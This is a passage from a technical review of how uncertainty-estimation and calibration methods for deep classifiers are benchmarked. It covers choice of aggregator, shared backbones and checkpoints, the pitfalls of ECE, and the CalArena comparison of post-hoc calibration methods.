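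Which ranking is more useful depends on the purpose. If the average probabilities are accurate, the prediction for A has a 40% chance of being wrong and the one for B has a 33% chance, so a system that can abstain should do so on A first. A developer looking for unfamiliar inputs might look at B first, because disagreement among the predictions suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

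The scores based on the largest probability also give very different confidences for B. The first class has a probability of 0.667 in the average prediction, but the average of the members' largest probabilities is 0.933, because it includes the third member's 0.90 for the other class. This makes 0.933 a poor estimate of the chance that the ensemble's answer is right.

### Effects on real methods

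On ImageNet, the choice of aggregator made little difference to how well HET-XL's scores predicted mistakes, and the disagreement measures did as well as the measures of total uncertainty. The choice made much more difference for the deep ensemble, where the disagreement measures were among the worst.

The average scores on CIFAR-10 suggest part of the reason. For the deep ensemble, average member entropy was 0.084 and mutual information, which measures disagreement, was 0.037, so disagreement made up about 31% of the total. For HET-XL, the values were 0.079 and 0.004, so disagreement made up only about 5%. When disagreement is that small, the entropy of the average prediction nearly equals the average entropy, and the two will usually rank inputs alike. This doesn't explain why HET-XL's disagreement scores also rank mistakes well on ImageNet. For that to happen, its small disagreements would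 have to rise and fall with the rest of its uncertainty.

In theory, disagreement should be most useful for detecting images unlike the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on an even mix of clean ImageNet images and artificially corrupted ones, at five levels of severity. For the Gaussian process (GP) method, both disagreement measures based on entropy or divergence did notably worse than the members' average entropy, which is supposed to reflect only ambiguity in the data. For Monte Carlo dropout, disagreement performed about as well as the other scores under mild corruption but fell behind as severity increased. Across the methods, average entropy almost always detected corrupted images better than mutual information did.

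The shallow ensemble's ranking depended heavily on the choice of aggregator. With its best aggregator, it detected corrupted ImageNet images better than any other method with second-order predictions. With mutual information, the aggregator favored by the theory, it did only about as well as the cross-entropy baseline.

An aggregator that works well on one dataset may not work well on another. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked combinations of method and aggregator on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52 for correctness AUROC and 0.37 for detecting corrupted images. The two experiments also used different networks, which may explain part of the disagreement between the rankings.

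### Six measures applied to identical predictions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the measure from that of the model in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trained six kinds of model that make several predictions per input, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs of each, and scored each set of predictions with six measures of epistemic uncertainty.

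Three of the measures (mutual information, label-wise variance and the Wasserstein distance) treat the predictions as a distribution. Label-wise variance equals the average variance of the probabilities times the number of classes, so it ranks inputs exactly as the average variance does. The Wasserstein distance adds up how far the predictions lie from a single, central probability vector.

The other three use a credal set, a set of plausible probability vectors. This one contains every vector whose probability for each class lies between the lowest and highest values that the members predicted. The entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes. The generalized Hartley measure adds up the probability that the set assigns to each group of classes without dividing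 it among them, giving larger groups more weight.

This table shows results for two of the benchmarks, averaged over the six kinds of model. In the detection task, the unfamiliar images are house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| Measure | AUAC on CIFAR-10 | AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.982 | 0.769 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 |
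| Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 |

The AUAC scores span only 0.006, while the detection scores span 0.065. Wang and colleagues explain that different measures can lead a system to reject nearly the same inputs. Even when the rejected inputs differ, the accuracy of the accepted ones may barely change, because the predictions are the same and most are correct. AUAC therefore distinguishes aggregators poorly, and the clustering that Mucsányi and colleagues found on AUAC could hide differences that would matter in another task.

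The Wasserstein distance had a higher average score than mutual information on all eight of the main benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it captures the spread of the predictions more directly. The two measures can differ, for example, when two members give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.89 for one image, and 0.55 and 0.45 for another. The members differ by 0.10 in both cases, so the Wasserstein distance is the same, but mutual information is 0.026 for the first image and 0.005 for the second. Mutual information therefore ranks the first image as much more uncertain, even though the members confidently choose the same class for that image and choose different classes for the second.

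The entropy difference did worst on all four selective prediction benchmarks, perhaps because it can give the same value to sets with very different uncertainty. With two classes, a set of probabilities from 0.5 to 1 has the same entropy difference as a set from 0 to 1, although the wider set gives no information about which class is correct. The generalized Hartley measure did best at detection, but it requires a calculation over every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 10^301, which makes the measure unusable there.

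All six measures are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them finds mistakes better than the entropy of the average prediction or plain confidence does.

### Reporting the best result for each method

Mucsányi and colleagues sensibly report each method's best aggregator to avoid penalizing it for a poor choice of formula. If they had scored every method by mutual information, the deep ensemble would have looked bad at predicting mistakes, although the same five networks can produce a much better score without extra computation. The choice of aggregator does not affect accuracy, because the predicted class always comes from the ordinary average.

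But the rule allows more scores for some methods than for others. A method with second-order predictions can use any of the aggregators, and HetClassNN gets extra versions of the variance scores. Most deterministic methods, which make one prediction per input, get only their standard score, though DDU uses its best-performing score for everything except detecting corrupted images. Even with the full list, the baseline would have fewer distinct scores, because with a single prediction the two averages coincide and every disagreement measure is zero. That leaves only entropy, the largest probability and the Dempster-Shafer value. A fairer test would also include scores designed for single networks, such as the one that Cattelan and Silva used to repair EfficientNet-V2-XL.

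All nine methods that ranked above the baseline in correctness AUROC make second-order predictions, as do all five that beat it in AUAC. The extra chances may have helped them, but averaging several predictions can also improve accuracy, and some of the deterministic methods were designed for other tasks. Their small leads are therefore weak evidence that they estimate uncertainty better. The evidence that methods perform similarly is stronger, because most stayed close to the baseline even with the extra chances.

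Mucsányi and colleagues chose learning rates and weight decay on validation images but do not specify which images they used to choose the aggregators. They recommend treating the aggregator as a hyperparameter, which would normally mean choosing it on validation data. If they instead chose the aggregators with the best test results, the reported scores are slightly too high.

On ImageNet, the effect of luck would be small. With 40,000 test images, an error rate of 21.5% and an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error of the measured AUROC is about 0.003. If eleven equally good aggregators had independent errors of that size, the best would appear about 0.004 better than it was. Real aggregators use the same predictions, so their errors are correlated and the apparent gain would be smaller. With 500 test images, the same calculation gives an apparent gain of up to 0.04, more than most of the differences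 between methods on ImageNet. A hospital comparing methods on a small set of scans should therefore choose the aggregator on separate data.

A user can choose an aggregator for finding ordinary mistakes by testing several on labelled examples from the intended setting. Choosing one for detecting unfamiliar inputs requires examples of such inputs, and the inputs that cause trouble later may be nothing like them, however large the validation set is.

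Using different aggregators for different tasks is less of a problem. Once a system has made its predictions, computing two scores takes little more computation than computing one. The system could use one score to decide which cases to decline and another to report its confidence. But the user has to choose both scores before seeing the results, so a benchmark that reports the best score for each task shows only what a good choice could have achieved.

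### Fixing the measure in advance

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this selection in *probly*, which introduces a Python package for uncertainty methods and uses it for a new benchmark. For selective prediction, they score each method by its total uncertainty or, if it has no such measure, by another measure from the paper that proposed the method.

Hofman and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and averaged the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (equivalent to AUAC) over three runs. A single network with no added method was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included some that use distributions and some that use credal sets, so they concluded that how the ensemble was built probably mattered more than how it represented uncertainty. The two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, were consistently worse than the single network.

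These results were obtained with a different rule for choosing the score, but they support Mucsányi and colleagues' findings that the ordinary network is hard to beat at abstention and that the evidential methods fall below it. Neither finding is therefore likely to come from picking the best aggregator after seeing the results. Hofman and colleagues' results don't settle whether EDL is better at ranking its own mistakes, because their measure also rewards accuracy, and EDL's lead in the earlier study was in AUROC.

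The single network did less well at detecting unfamiliar images, a task that Hofman and colleagues scored by epistemic uncertainty and tested on photographs of textures and of wildlife. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network, as did credal relative likelihood, which uses models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. EDL and PostNet were again among the worst.

Hofman and colleagues compared measures most directly in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. Epistemic uncertainty should in theory be ideal for this, since it is the uncertainty that more data could reduce. They compared each method's own measure with random selection and two simple rules. Margin sampling chooses the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability, and least-confidence sampling chooses those with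 the lowest top probability.

On two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most failed to beat one with random sampling. Choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Calibration methods, which represent only aleatoric uncertainty, were among the best performers. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are particularly informative.

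On CIFAR-10, ensembles did clearly better than the ordinary network with margin sampling. Ensembles that chose examples at random already matched that network, so most of the advantage came from their stronger predictions. Total uncertainty was again at least as good as epistemic uncertainty, though the gap was smaller than on one of the tabular datasets. As with corrupted images, the theoretically recommended measure was often not the best.

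### The same choice in image segmentation

Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 39 ways of producing these labels for driving scenes. One was a deterministic baseline, and the other 38 produced several predictions per image by applying dropout, flipping or resizing the image, adding earlier video frames, or combining these techniques.

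Smith and Ferrie had eleven uncertainty measures. The 38 methods that produce several predictions could use all of them, but the baseline could use only six, because the rest require more than one prediction. Smith and Ferrie note that using the same measure for every method would exclude the baseline if the measure needed several predictions, and might hold the other methods back if it didn't. They therefore used the best measure for each method, along with the better of two ways to combine pixel scores into one score per image.

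This gives the baseline more freedom than Mucsányi and colleagues gave theirs, but less than its competitors have. It also makes the reported results a best case. Smith and Ferrie had no separate held-out data, and one of their two evaluation sets has only 500 images, so luck in choosing a measure could matter more than on ImageNet.

Even so, in panoptic segmentation, where the model must also separate individual objects such as two adjacent cars, the baseline was often better than the methods with several predictions at identifying images with poor segmentations. The measures favored its competitors, which makes this result more convincing. The baseline did better partly because some techniques made the segmentations themselves worse. The methods with several predictions, however, often improved on the baseline by more than 10% at detecting images with an unfamiliar object added.

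No measure was best at every task. The entropy of the average prediction was best at finding poor panoptic segmentations. In semantic segmentation, which only assigns a class to each pixel, average entropy roughly tied with a score that combined class and object confidence. Mutual information was clearly best at detecting unfamiliar objects, which was not the case in Mucsányi and colleagues' tests with corrupted images.

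This may be because corruption affects the whole image, whereas Smith and Ferrie compared otherwise identical scenes with and without an added object. In addition, 26 of their 39 configurations used earlier video frames, in which the added object did not appear. Predictions from those frames would naturally disagree with predictions from the current one, and Smith and Ferrie acknowledge that this made detection easier. Some of mutual information's lead may therefore come from the design of the test. That advantage would not appear if the unfamiliar object had already been in the camera's view for several seconds.

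## What a single shared backbone shows and what it hides

Even with a fair choice of aggregator, uncertainty methods are hard to compare if each runs on a different network. Correctness AUROC varied much more among Galil and colleagues' 523 classifiers than among the methods in the ResNet-50 study. A method tested on one of the best networks could therefore look much better than one tested on an average network, even if neither method had any effect.

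Mucsányi and colleagues wrote each method as a wrapper around the same ResNet-50. All the methods used the same training images, code base and number of tuning trials, so differences in architecture, data or code can't explain why one method scored higher than another.

To see what this leaves open, suppose that the score of method $m$ on backbone $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_b + \gamma_{mb} + \varepsilon_{mb}.$$

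Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the method's average effect, $\beta_b$ is the backbone's average effect, $\gamma_{mb}$ is the extra effect of using that method on that backbone, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ is chance variation. Subtracting the baseline's score on the same backbone gives

$$s_{mb} - s_{0b} = (\alpha_m - \alpha_0) + (\gamma_{mb} - \gamma_{0b}) + \text{noise}.$$

The main advantage of sharing a backbone is that the backbone's own effect cancels. But the other two effects appear only as a sum. A method that beats the baseline by 0.01 on a ResNet-50 might do so on every network, or it might do worse than the baseline on most others. Hofman and colleagues' later ImageNet experiments can't show which is true, because they also used a ResNet-50.

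### Ensembles from one checkpoint

Every ImageNet run in the study started from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's weights. The deep ensemble's five members therefore apparently shared all their ImageNet training before the last 50 passes through the data, although Mucsányi and colleagues describe them as independently trained.

This matters because averaging works best when the members make different mistakes. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of an average over $M$ members has variance

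$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{M} \right).$$

With five members, averaging removes 40% of the variance when the correlation is 0.5, but only 16% when it is 0.8.

Ensemble members fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to be similar. According to *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022), ensembles made by fine-tuning the language model BERT with different random seeds usually gain little, because the weights stay close to where they started. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that when training data were scarce, varying the pretraining produced better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning.

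The source of randomness can matter too. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) used the agreement between networks to predict their accuracy on corrupted images. For lightly fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, this worked only when the networks had different random initializations. For ResNet-18s trained from scratch, it worked with any source of randomness. The ImageNet checkpoint already had an output layer for the right 1,000 classes, so the ensemble's members may have had no random initialization.

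These results come mostly from light fine-tuning or small datasets. The ensemble members in the ResNet-50 study had much more opportunity to diverge, over fifty passes through more than a million images, so they may have lost little diversity. The deep ensemble still ranked first in AUAC and third in correctness AUROC. If the shared checkpoint did reduce its performance, an ensemble trained from scratch would have had a larger lead, and the methods would have clustered less tightly.

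*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) pretrained and fine-tuned a Vision Transformer three times with different random seeds, which takes more compute than sharing one pretrained backbone. The ensemble reached 82.19% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.67% for a single network. Measuring how much of that gain came from separate pretraining would require a second ensemble, fine-tuned from a single pretraining run.

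### Methods meant to shape the whole network

SNGP and DDU use spectral normalization throughout the network, but in the ImageNet experiments it was added only after the network had learned its features without it. If the checkpoint gave two quite different images almost the same features, 50 more passes might not have separated them. For EDL and PostNet, weights from an ordinary classifier also had to be adapted to a different kind of output. All four methods might do better if they were used from the start of training.

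There is some evidence that training from scratch would not help spectral normalization much. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, trained ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s from scratch on 266 ImageNet classes, with and without spectral normalization. It made little difference on those classes and slightly worsened detection of images from 266 other classes. They also tried a density score similar to DDU's and could not make it competitive. They did not test the full SNGP method, which could still benefit from training from scratch.

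They also suggest that most of their methods scored alike because hyperparameter searches let the methods "behave like ERM", meaning ordinary training. Many methods have a setting that controls how strongly they alter the network. If a strong setting hurts the validation score, the search picks a weak one, which leaves the result close to the baseline. In that case, the similar scores indicate that the methods didn't help on that network, but they don't show that very different approaches independently reached the same limit.

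### Unequal tuning and unequal accuracy

The search in the ResNet-50 study selected settings by correctness AUROC, so it could favour settings that make more mistakes if the extra mistakes are easy to detect. This may partly explain the lower accuracy of EDL and PostNet. Selecting by log loss, as Belghazi and Lopez-Paz did, would have penalized lower accuracy more directly.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials also favours methods with few settings. Ten trials cover temperature scaling's single parameter far better than they cover SNGP's settings, which include where and how to normalize.

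The methods also used validation images unequally. All of them used the images for tuning, but only DDU, temperature scaling, Laplace and Mahalanobis needed them to fit part of their uncertainty estimate.

### Giving every method its best temperature

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, fitted a temperature for each method before comparing log losses. They found that this could change the ranking of the methods, including which one came first.

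In one example, test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over randomly altered copies of each image, appeared to worsen the log loss of ResNet-50 ensembles on ImageNet. Augmentation improved the log loss once the ensembles with and without it were each set to their best temperature.

A two-class example shows how such a reversal can happen. Classifier A is right 80% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.80, so its log loss is 0.50. Classifier B is right 82% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.65, so its log loss is 0.54. A temperature of about 0.41 corrects B's underconfidence by raising its confidence to 0.82, which lowers its log loss to 0.47, below A's.

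Fitting the temperatures also made the methods perform more alike. On three architectures, ordinary networks usually matched networks that used dropout, a Laplace approximation or variational inference (which learns a distribution over the weights). This was evidence of clustering four years before the nineteen-method study, on a score that reflects both ranking and calibration. After temperature scaling, log loss correlated with accuracy at above 0.95, which suggests that much of the remaining difference between networks was in their accuracy.

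Ashukha and colleagues introduced the deep ensemble equivalent to compare ensembling techniques on a common scale. A technique's score is the number of independently trained networks whose averaged predictions perform as well as the technique. On the project's web page, Ashukha and Lyzhov give the example of a technique that averages 100 predictions and scores 5, which means that five independent networks would do equally well. Most popular techniques needed dozens of predictions to match only a few independent networks.

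This measure would be a good way to test the effect of the shared checkpoint. If five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint performed only as well as two trained from scratch, the ImageNet study would have substantially underestimated deep ensembles.

Ashukha and colleagues also argue that correctness AUROC can't be compared between models, because each model makes different mistakes and so each score measures performance on a different detection problem. This objection seems too strict for models with nearly the same accuracy and mostly the same mistakes. It doesn't apply to temperature scaling, which leaves every predicted class unchanged. It is more serious for EDL and PostNet because their accuracy is lower.

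### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The nineteen-method study also uses a second backbone, a Wide ResNet, for CIFAR-10. The table shows how closely the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings of methods and aggregators agreed on all thirteen scores.

| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| Accuracy-adjusted AUAC (rAULC) | 0.575 |
| AUAC | 0.531 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.515 |
| Human disagreement, log score | 0.486 |
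| E-AURC | 0.424 |
| Detecting corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Correctness, log score | 0.360 |
| Human disagreement, Brier score | 0.354 |
| Human disagreement, AUROC | 0.292 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Correctness, Brier score | 0.164 |
| Human disagreement, rank correlation | 0.084 |

Nine of the thirteen correlations are 0.5 or less, and the best method differs on nine of the thirteen scores. For normally distributed scores, a rank correlation of 0.61 means two randomly chosen entries keep their order about 72% of the time. At 0.164, they do so about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

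Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 results should not be used to estimate ImageNet results. That is good practical advice, but the experiment doesn't show why the results differ, because the dataset and backbone changed together, along with much else. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, so the deep ensemble's members no longer shared a checkpoint. Training also used a different optimizer and a batch size of 128 instead of 2,048. EDL's penalty was up to 1,000 times as strong, and Laplace used a different approximation to make its predictions.

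Clustering probably lowers some of these correlations, because small chance differences can reorder methods that have almost the same score. The ECE results fit this explanation, since the methods differed clearly on ECE and its ranking was the most stable. Rank correlations also do not reflect the size of the score differences behind a reversal. A reversal between two methods that differ by 0.002 in AUROC hardly matters to a user, but one that moves a method from the best ECE to the worst does.

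The low correlation for accuracy is more troubling, because AUAC depends heavily on accuracy. A method that preserves accuracy on one network and dataset may not do so on another, so users need to recheck accuracy as well as the uncertainty scores.

### The same methods on a ResNet and a transformer

In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) kept the datasets the same and tested eleven methods on two backbones, a ResNet-50 and a medium-sized Vision Transformer. They started every network from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet and trained it there for another 32 epochs. They then tested the networks, without further training, on photographs of birds, cars and products from classes the networks had not seen.

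The networks couldn't name the new classes, so the test used embeddings, the lists of features a network computes for each image. An embedding counted as correct if the most similar embedding in the dataset came from an image of the same class. The uncertainty score was the probability that an incorrect embedding had higher uncertainty than a correct one, so 0.5 again corresponds to guessing.

No method did well. The best scored 0.569, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the new classes scored 0.68. The methods' ranking also depended on the backbone.

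| Method | Rank on ResNet-50 | Rank on Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MCInfoNCE | 1 | 11 |
| nivMF | 2 | 4 |
| ELK | 3 | 2 |
| Loss prediction | 4 | 1 |
| HIB | 5 | 5 |
| Shallow ensemble | 6 | 8 |
| InfoNCE | 7 | 10 |
| MC dropout | 8 | 9 |
| HET-XL | 9 | 6 |
| SNGP | 10 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy baseline | 11 | 7 |

InfoNCE learns without class labels by giving two altered versions of the same image similar embeddings. MCInfoNCE, nivMF, ELK and HIB represent each image as a distribution over embeddings, so an ambiguous image can have a wider distribution.

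MCInfoNCE fell from first on the ResNet to last on the transformer, while SNGP rose from tenth to third. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.08, but that figure is imprecise with just eleven methods, and removing MCInfoNCE alone raises it to 0.44. Someone who had tested only the ResNet would still have chosen the worst method for the transformer.

Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another. Loss prediction ranked first on the transformer and fourth on the ResNet, but seventeenth of eighteen in correctness AUROC in the later ImageNet study. Across all models and settings in the URL experiments, the rank correlation between the uncertainty score on ImageNet's familiar classes and the score on new classes was 0.09.

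Kirchhof and colleagues also found that tuning for the uncertainty score, an AUROC, can make the embeddings worse. For 14 of the 22 combinations of method and backbone, the settings with the best uncertainty score performed substantially differently from those with the best embeddings. For HIB on the transformer, choosing settings by uncertainty score raised that score by 0.01 but lowered the share of correct embeddings by 0.21. This would have looked like an improvement on a benchmark that reported only the uncertainty score.

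### Foundation models

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Training several from scratch is usually too expensive, so practitioners normally start from one checkpoint. The nineteen-method study's shared checkpoint is therefore realistic for these models, and the main question is how to make an ensemble diverse despite it.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, build this constraint into their method. They split each pretrained weight matrix into

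$$W = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain directions in the network's features and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ determines how strongly each direction counts. The members share $U$ and $V$, but each learns its own $\Sigma$. Each starts with random changes of about 1% to those strengths, and training then moves the members further apart. For a transformer with 768 features per layer, four members add only about 0.5% to the number of weights, apart from their separate output layers.

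The method performed about as well as an ensemble of full networks. It relies on the pretrained directions being meaningful, so its benefit should depend on the backbone. Turkoglu and colleagues compared it with other ensembling schemes on a randomly initialized network and on two generations of the pretrained vision model DINO. Its lead over the other schemes grew as the backbone became stronger. A test on the randomly initialized network alone would have missed most of the benefit.

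Other recent studies also use several backbones. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) tested five methods on three sizes of a model that estimates distances in photographs. Comparing sizes can show whether a method works better at one size, but not whether it works well on a different family of networks.

*VLM-UQBench* (2026) covers nine general uncertainty methods and nine models that process images and text. It also includes five methods designed for such models, but tests them mainly on two or three models. These gaps are hard to avoid because some methods need token probabilities, which commercial models may not provide. The newest methods therefore have the least evidence about how well they generalize.

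*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses a more complete design to study models that operate software by clicking on the screen. It scores 27 methods on every combination of four models and four datasets, so model and dataset no longer change together. Each result is an average over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. Averaging reduces the effect of any one split, but it doesn't measure how much retraining the models would change the results.

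### Crossing methods with backbones

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz provide a small example of what a crossed design can reveal. They compared a single ordinary network with an ensemble of five, using both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The figures are for networks without temperature scaling or spectral normalization.

| Backbone | ECE, one network | ECE, five networks | Log loss, one network | Log loss, five networks |
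|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 1.139 | 1.017 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.952 | 0.855 |

Ensembling lowered the ResNet-50's ECE by 0.020 and left the ResNet-18's unchanged, so the average improvement of 0.010 describes neither network. The difference between the networks is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.003 or less. Log loss improved by about 0.1 on both, so the overall benefit of ensembling was more consistent than its effect on calibration.

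An experiment of this kind with all nineteen methods would need several unrelated families of networks, tested on the same data, and repeated training runs for each combination of method and backbone to separate the interaction $\gamma_{mb}$ from chance. If most methods stayed close to the baseline on every backbone, the case for using plain softmax confidence to rank predictions would be much stronger. If some methods helped only on particular networks, their average scores would be a poor guide, and users would have to test them on their own network. Networks with poor softmax rankings, such as EfficientNet-V2-XL, would be especially useful to include, because the ResNet-50's ranking may already have been too good for a method to improve much.

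Compute is the main obstacle to comparing methods on more than one backbone. Repeating the nineteen-method study on five similar backbones would take more than seven years of GPU time. Methods that leave the trained network unchanged need far less compute to compare, because researchers can save each network's outputs once and apply every method to them.

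## A comparison of post-hoc calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments

CalArena, a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, uses such saved outputs to compare post-hoc calibration methods in 1,791 experiments. The nineteen-method study used only two networks, so CalArena is a much better test of whether calibration methods score alike. It ranks the methods by a proper scoring rule because ECE is a poor guide to which is best.

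### Why a low ECE can mislead

Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel out within a bin. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 predictions. The model gets 450 of them wrong, each with a confidence of 0.52, and the other 550 right, each with a confidence of 0.58. With bins of width 0.1, all the predictions share a bin with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.55, so the ECE is only 0.003. With bins of width 0.05, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE rises to 0.465.

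Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited test data, binning can underestimate calibration error but never overestimate it. They recalibrated an ImageNet network and measured its calibration error with increasingly fine bins. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02, but the results with finer bins suggested the true error was at least twice as high.

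When test data are limited, fine bins have the opposite problem. Chance differences between accuracy and confidence raise the ECE, as they did in the 2021 comparison with 5,000 bins. Even with 100 predictions in each bin, a perfectly calibrated network with confidences near 0.75 would have an average ECE of about 0.035.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, showed that computing ECE amounts to fitting a calibration function to the test data. More bins make that function more flexible, so the paper suggests choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which means fitting the function on part of the data and keeping the number of bins whose function best predicts the rest. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes another remedy, putting the same number of predictions in each bin, because confident networks otherwise have most of their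 predictions in the last few.

These choices can change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight recalibration methods to one CIFAR-10 network and ranked them by each of 32 versions of calibration error. Six of the eight came first on at least one version. Temperature scaling was first on standard ECE but fifth when the bins held equal numbers of predictions. Because the comparison used only one network, some of these reversals may reflect tiny differences. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) examined the consistency of calibration metrics using 117,702 convolutional networks.

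Standard ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. The 10% matters a great deal to the patient, but ECE uses only the 50%.

Finally, ECE doesn't penalize a method for destroying information, as with the forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain. In CalArena, one form of histogram binning, which replaces probabilities with the frequencies observed in each bin, improved the average ECE of eight ImageNet networks by 0.028 but lowered their accuracy by 74 percentage points.

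This is probably because the method calibrates each of the 1,000 classes separately, with ten bins that hold equal numbers of images. Only about one image in 1,000 belongs to a given class, while the top bin holds one image in ten. Even if every image of the class lands in that bin, the class makes up only about 1% of it. Each image is in the top bin for about 100 classes on average, so many classes end up almost tied. The network is then usually wrong, but its confidence is also very low, so its ECE is low.

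### Measuring calibration error without bins

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a measure for yes-or-no outcomes that needs no bins. Sort the predictions by forecast probability, let $z_i$ be the $i$-th forecast, and let $y_i$ be its outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The measure multiplies the errors of neighbouring predictions:

$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - z_i)(y_{i+1} - z_{i+1}).$$

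If the forecasts are calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average zero. If forecasts around some value are consistently too high or too low, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, so their products are positive on average. For the 1,000 predictions that had an ECE of 0.003, the average product is 0.218. Its square root, 0.47, is on the same scale as ECE and is close to the ECE with narrower bins.

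On average, the measure is no higher than the true squared calibration error. It can be much lower if the error fluctuates sharply as the forecast changes, and Chatterjee and Barber show that no estimator can avoid this kind of problem without assumptions.

Their general guarantee is also loose. With 10,000 predictions, it ensures only that the measured value is within about 0.03 of its average at least 95% of the time. That margin is far larger than 0.0025, the squared error of forecasts that are always off by 0.05. Typical chance errors should be much smaller than the margin, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 for a calibrated model whose forecasts are all near 0.9.

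### Post-hoc improvement

Comparing post-hoc methods doesn't require an estimate of the calibration error itself. Berta and colleagues measure how much each method lowers a proper score on test data. If $f$ is the original model, $g$ is the calibration function and $\ell$ is the loss, the post-hoc improvement is

$$\Phi_\ell(g) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)].$$

A positive value means the method helped. The comparison mainly uses the Brier score, because the log loss becomes infinite when a method gives the true class a probability of zero.

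A proper score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. Post-hoc calibration can't reduce the second part, because the calibration function sees only the model's output and has to treat two inputs with the same output alike. Refinement error can rise only if the function merges different outputs. Post-hoc improvement therefore equals

$$\Phi_\ell(g) = \text{reduction in calibration error} - \text{increase in refinement error}.$$

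For the ten invented predictions from the first section, using each bin's observed accuracy gives an improvement of 0.055, while using the overall accuracy for all ten gives 0.015. The two changes would score the same on a measure of calibration alone.

The expected improvement can't exceed the model's original calibration error, which is unknown. When every method brings only a small improvement, the model may have been well calibrated already, or the methods may all have missed the same errors.

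### Seven benchmarks and their methods

Each experiment in CalArena pairs a trained model with a dataset. Berta and colleagues fitted every method to the model's predictions on held-out data and scored it on separate test data. Most of the experiments use tabular data.

| Benchmark | Models | Number of models | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | Mostly classical, such as random forests | 8 | 104 | 832 |
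| TabArena, two classes | Recent neural networks for tables | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Vision, two classes | Image networks | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| TabRepo, more classes | Mostly classical | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| TabArena, more classes | Recent neural networks for tables | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Vision, more classes | Image networks | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Image networks | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The comparison covers 19 methods on the two-class tasks and 19 on the smaller multiclass tasks, with some methods used on both. The methods fall into five broad groups.

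| Approach | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Replaces probabilities with frequencies observed in bins | Histogram binning, Bayesian binning |
| Isotonic | Fits a function that never decreases | Isotonic regression, Venn-Abers |
| Logistic | Rescales or shifts the logits | Temperature, Platt, vector and matrix scaling |
| Smoothing | Fits a smooth curve or averages nearby cases | Spline and kernel calibration |
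| Decision trees | Trains a general-purpose classifier on the probabilities | CatBoost, XGBoost |

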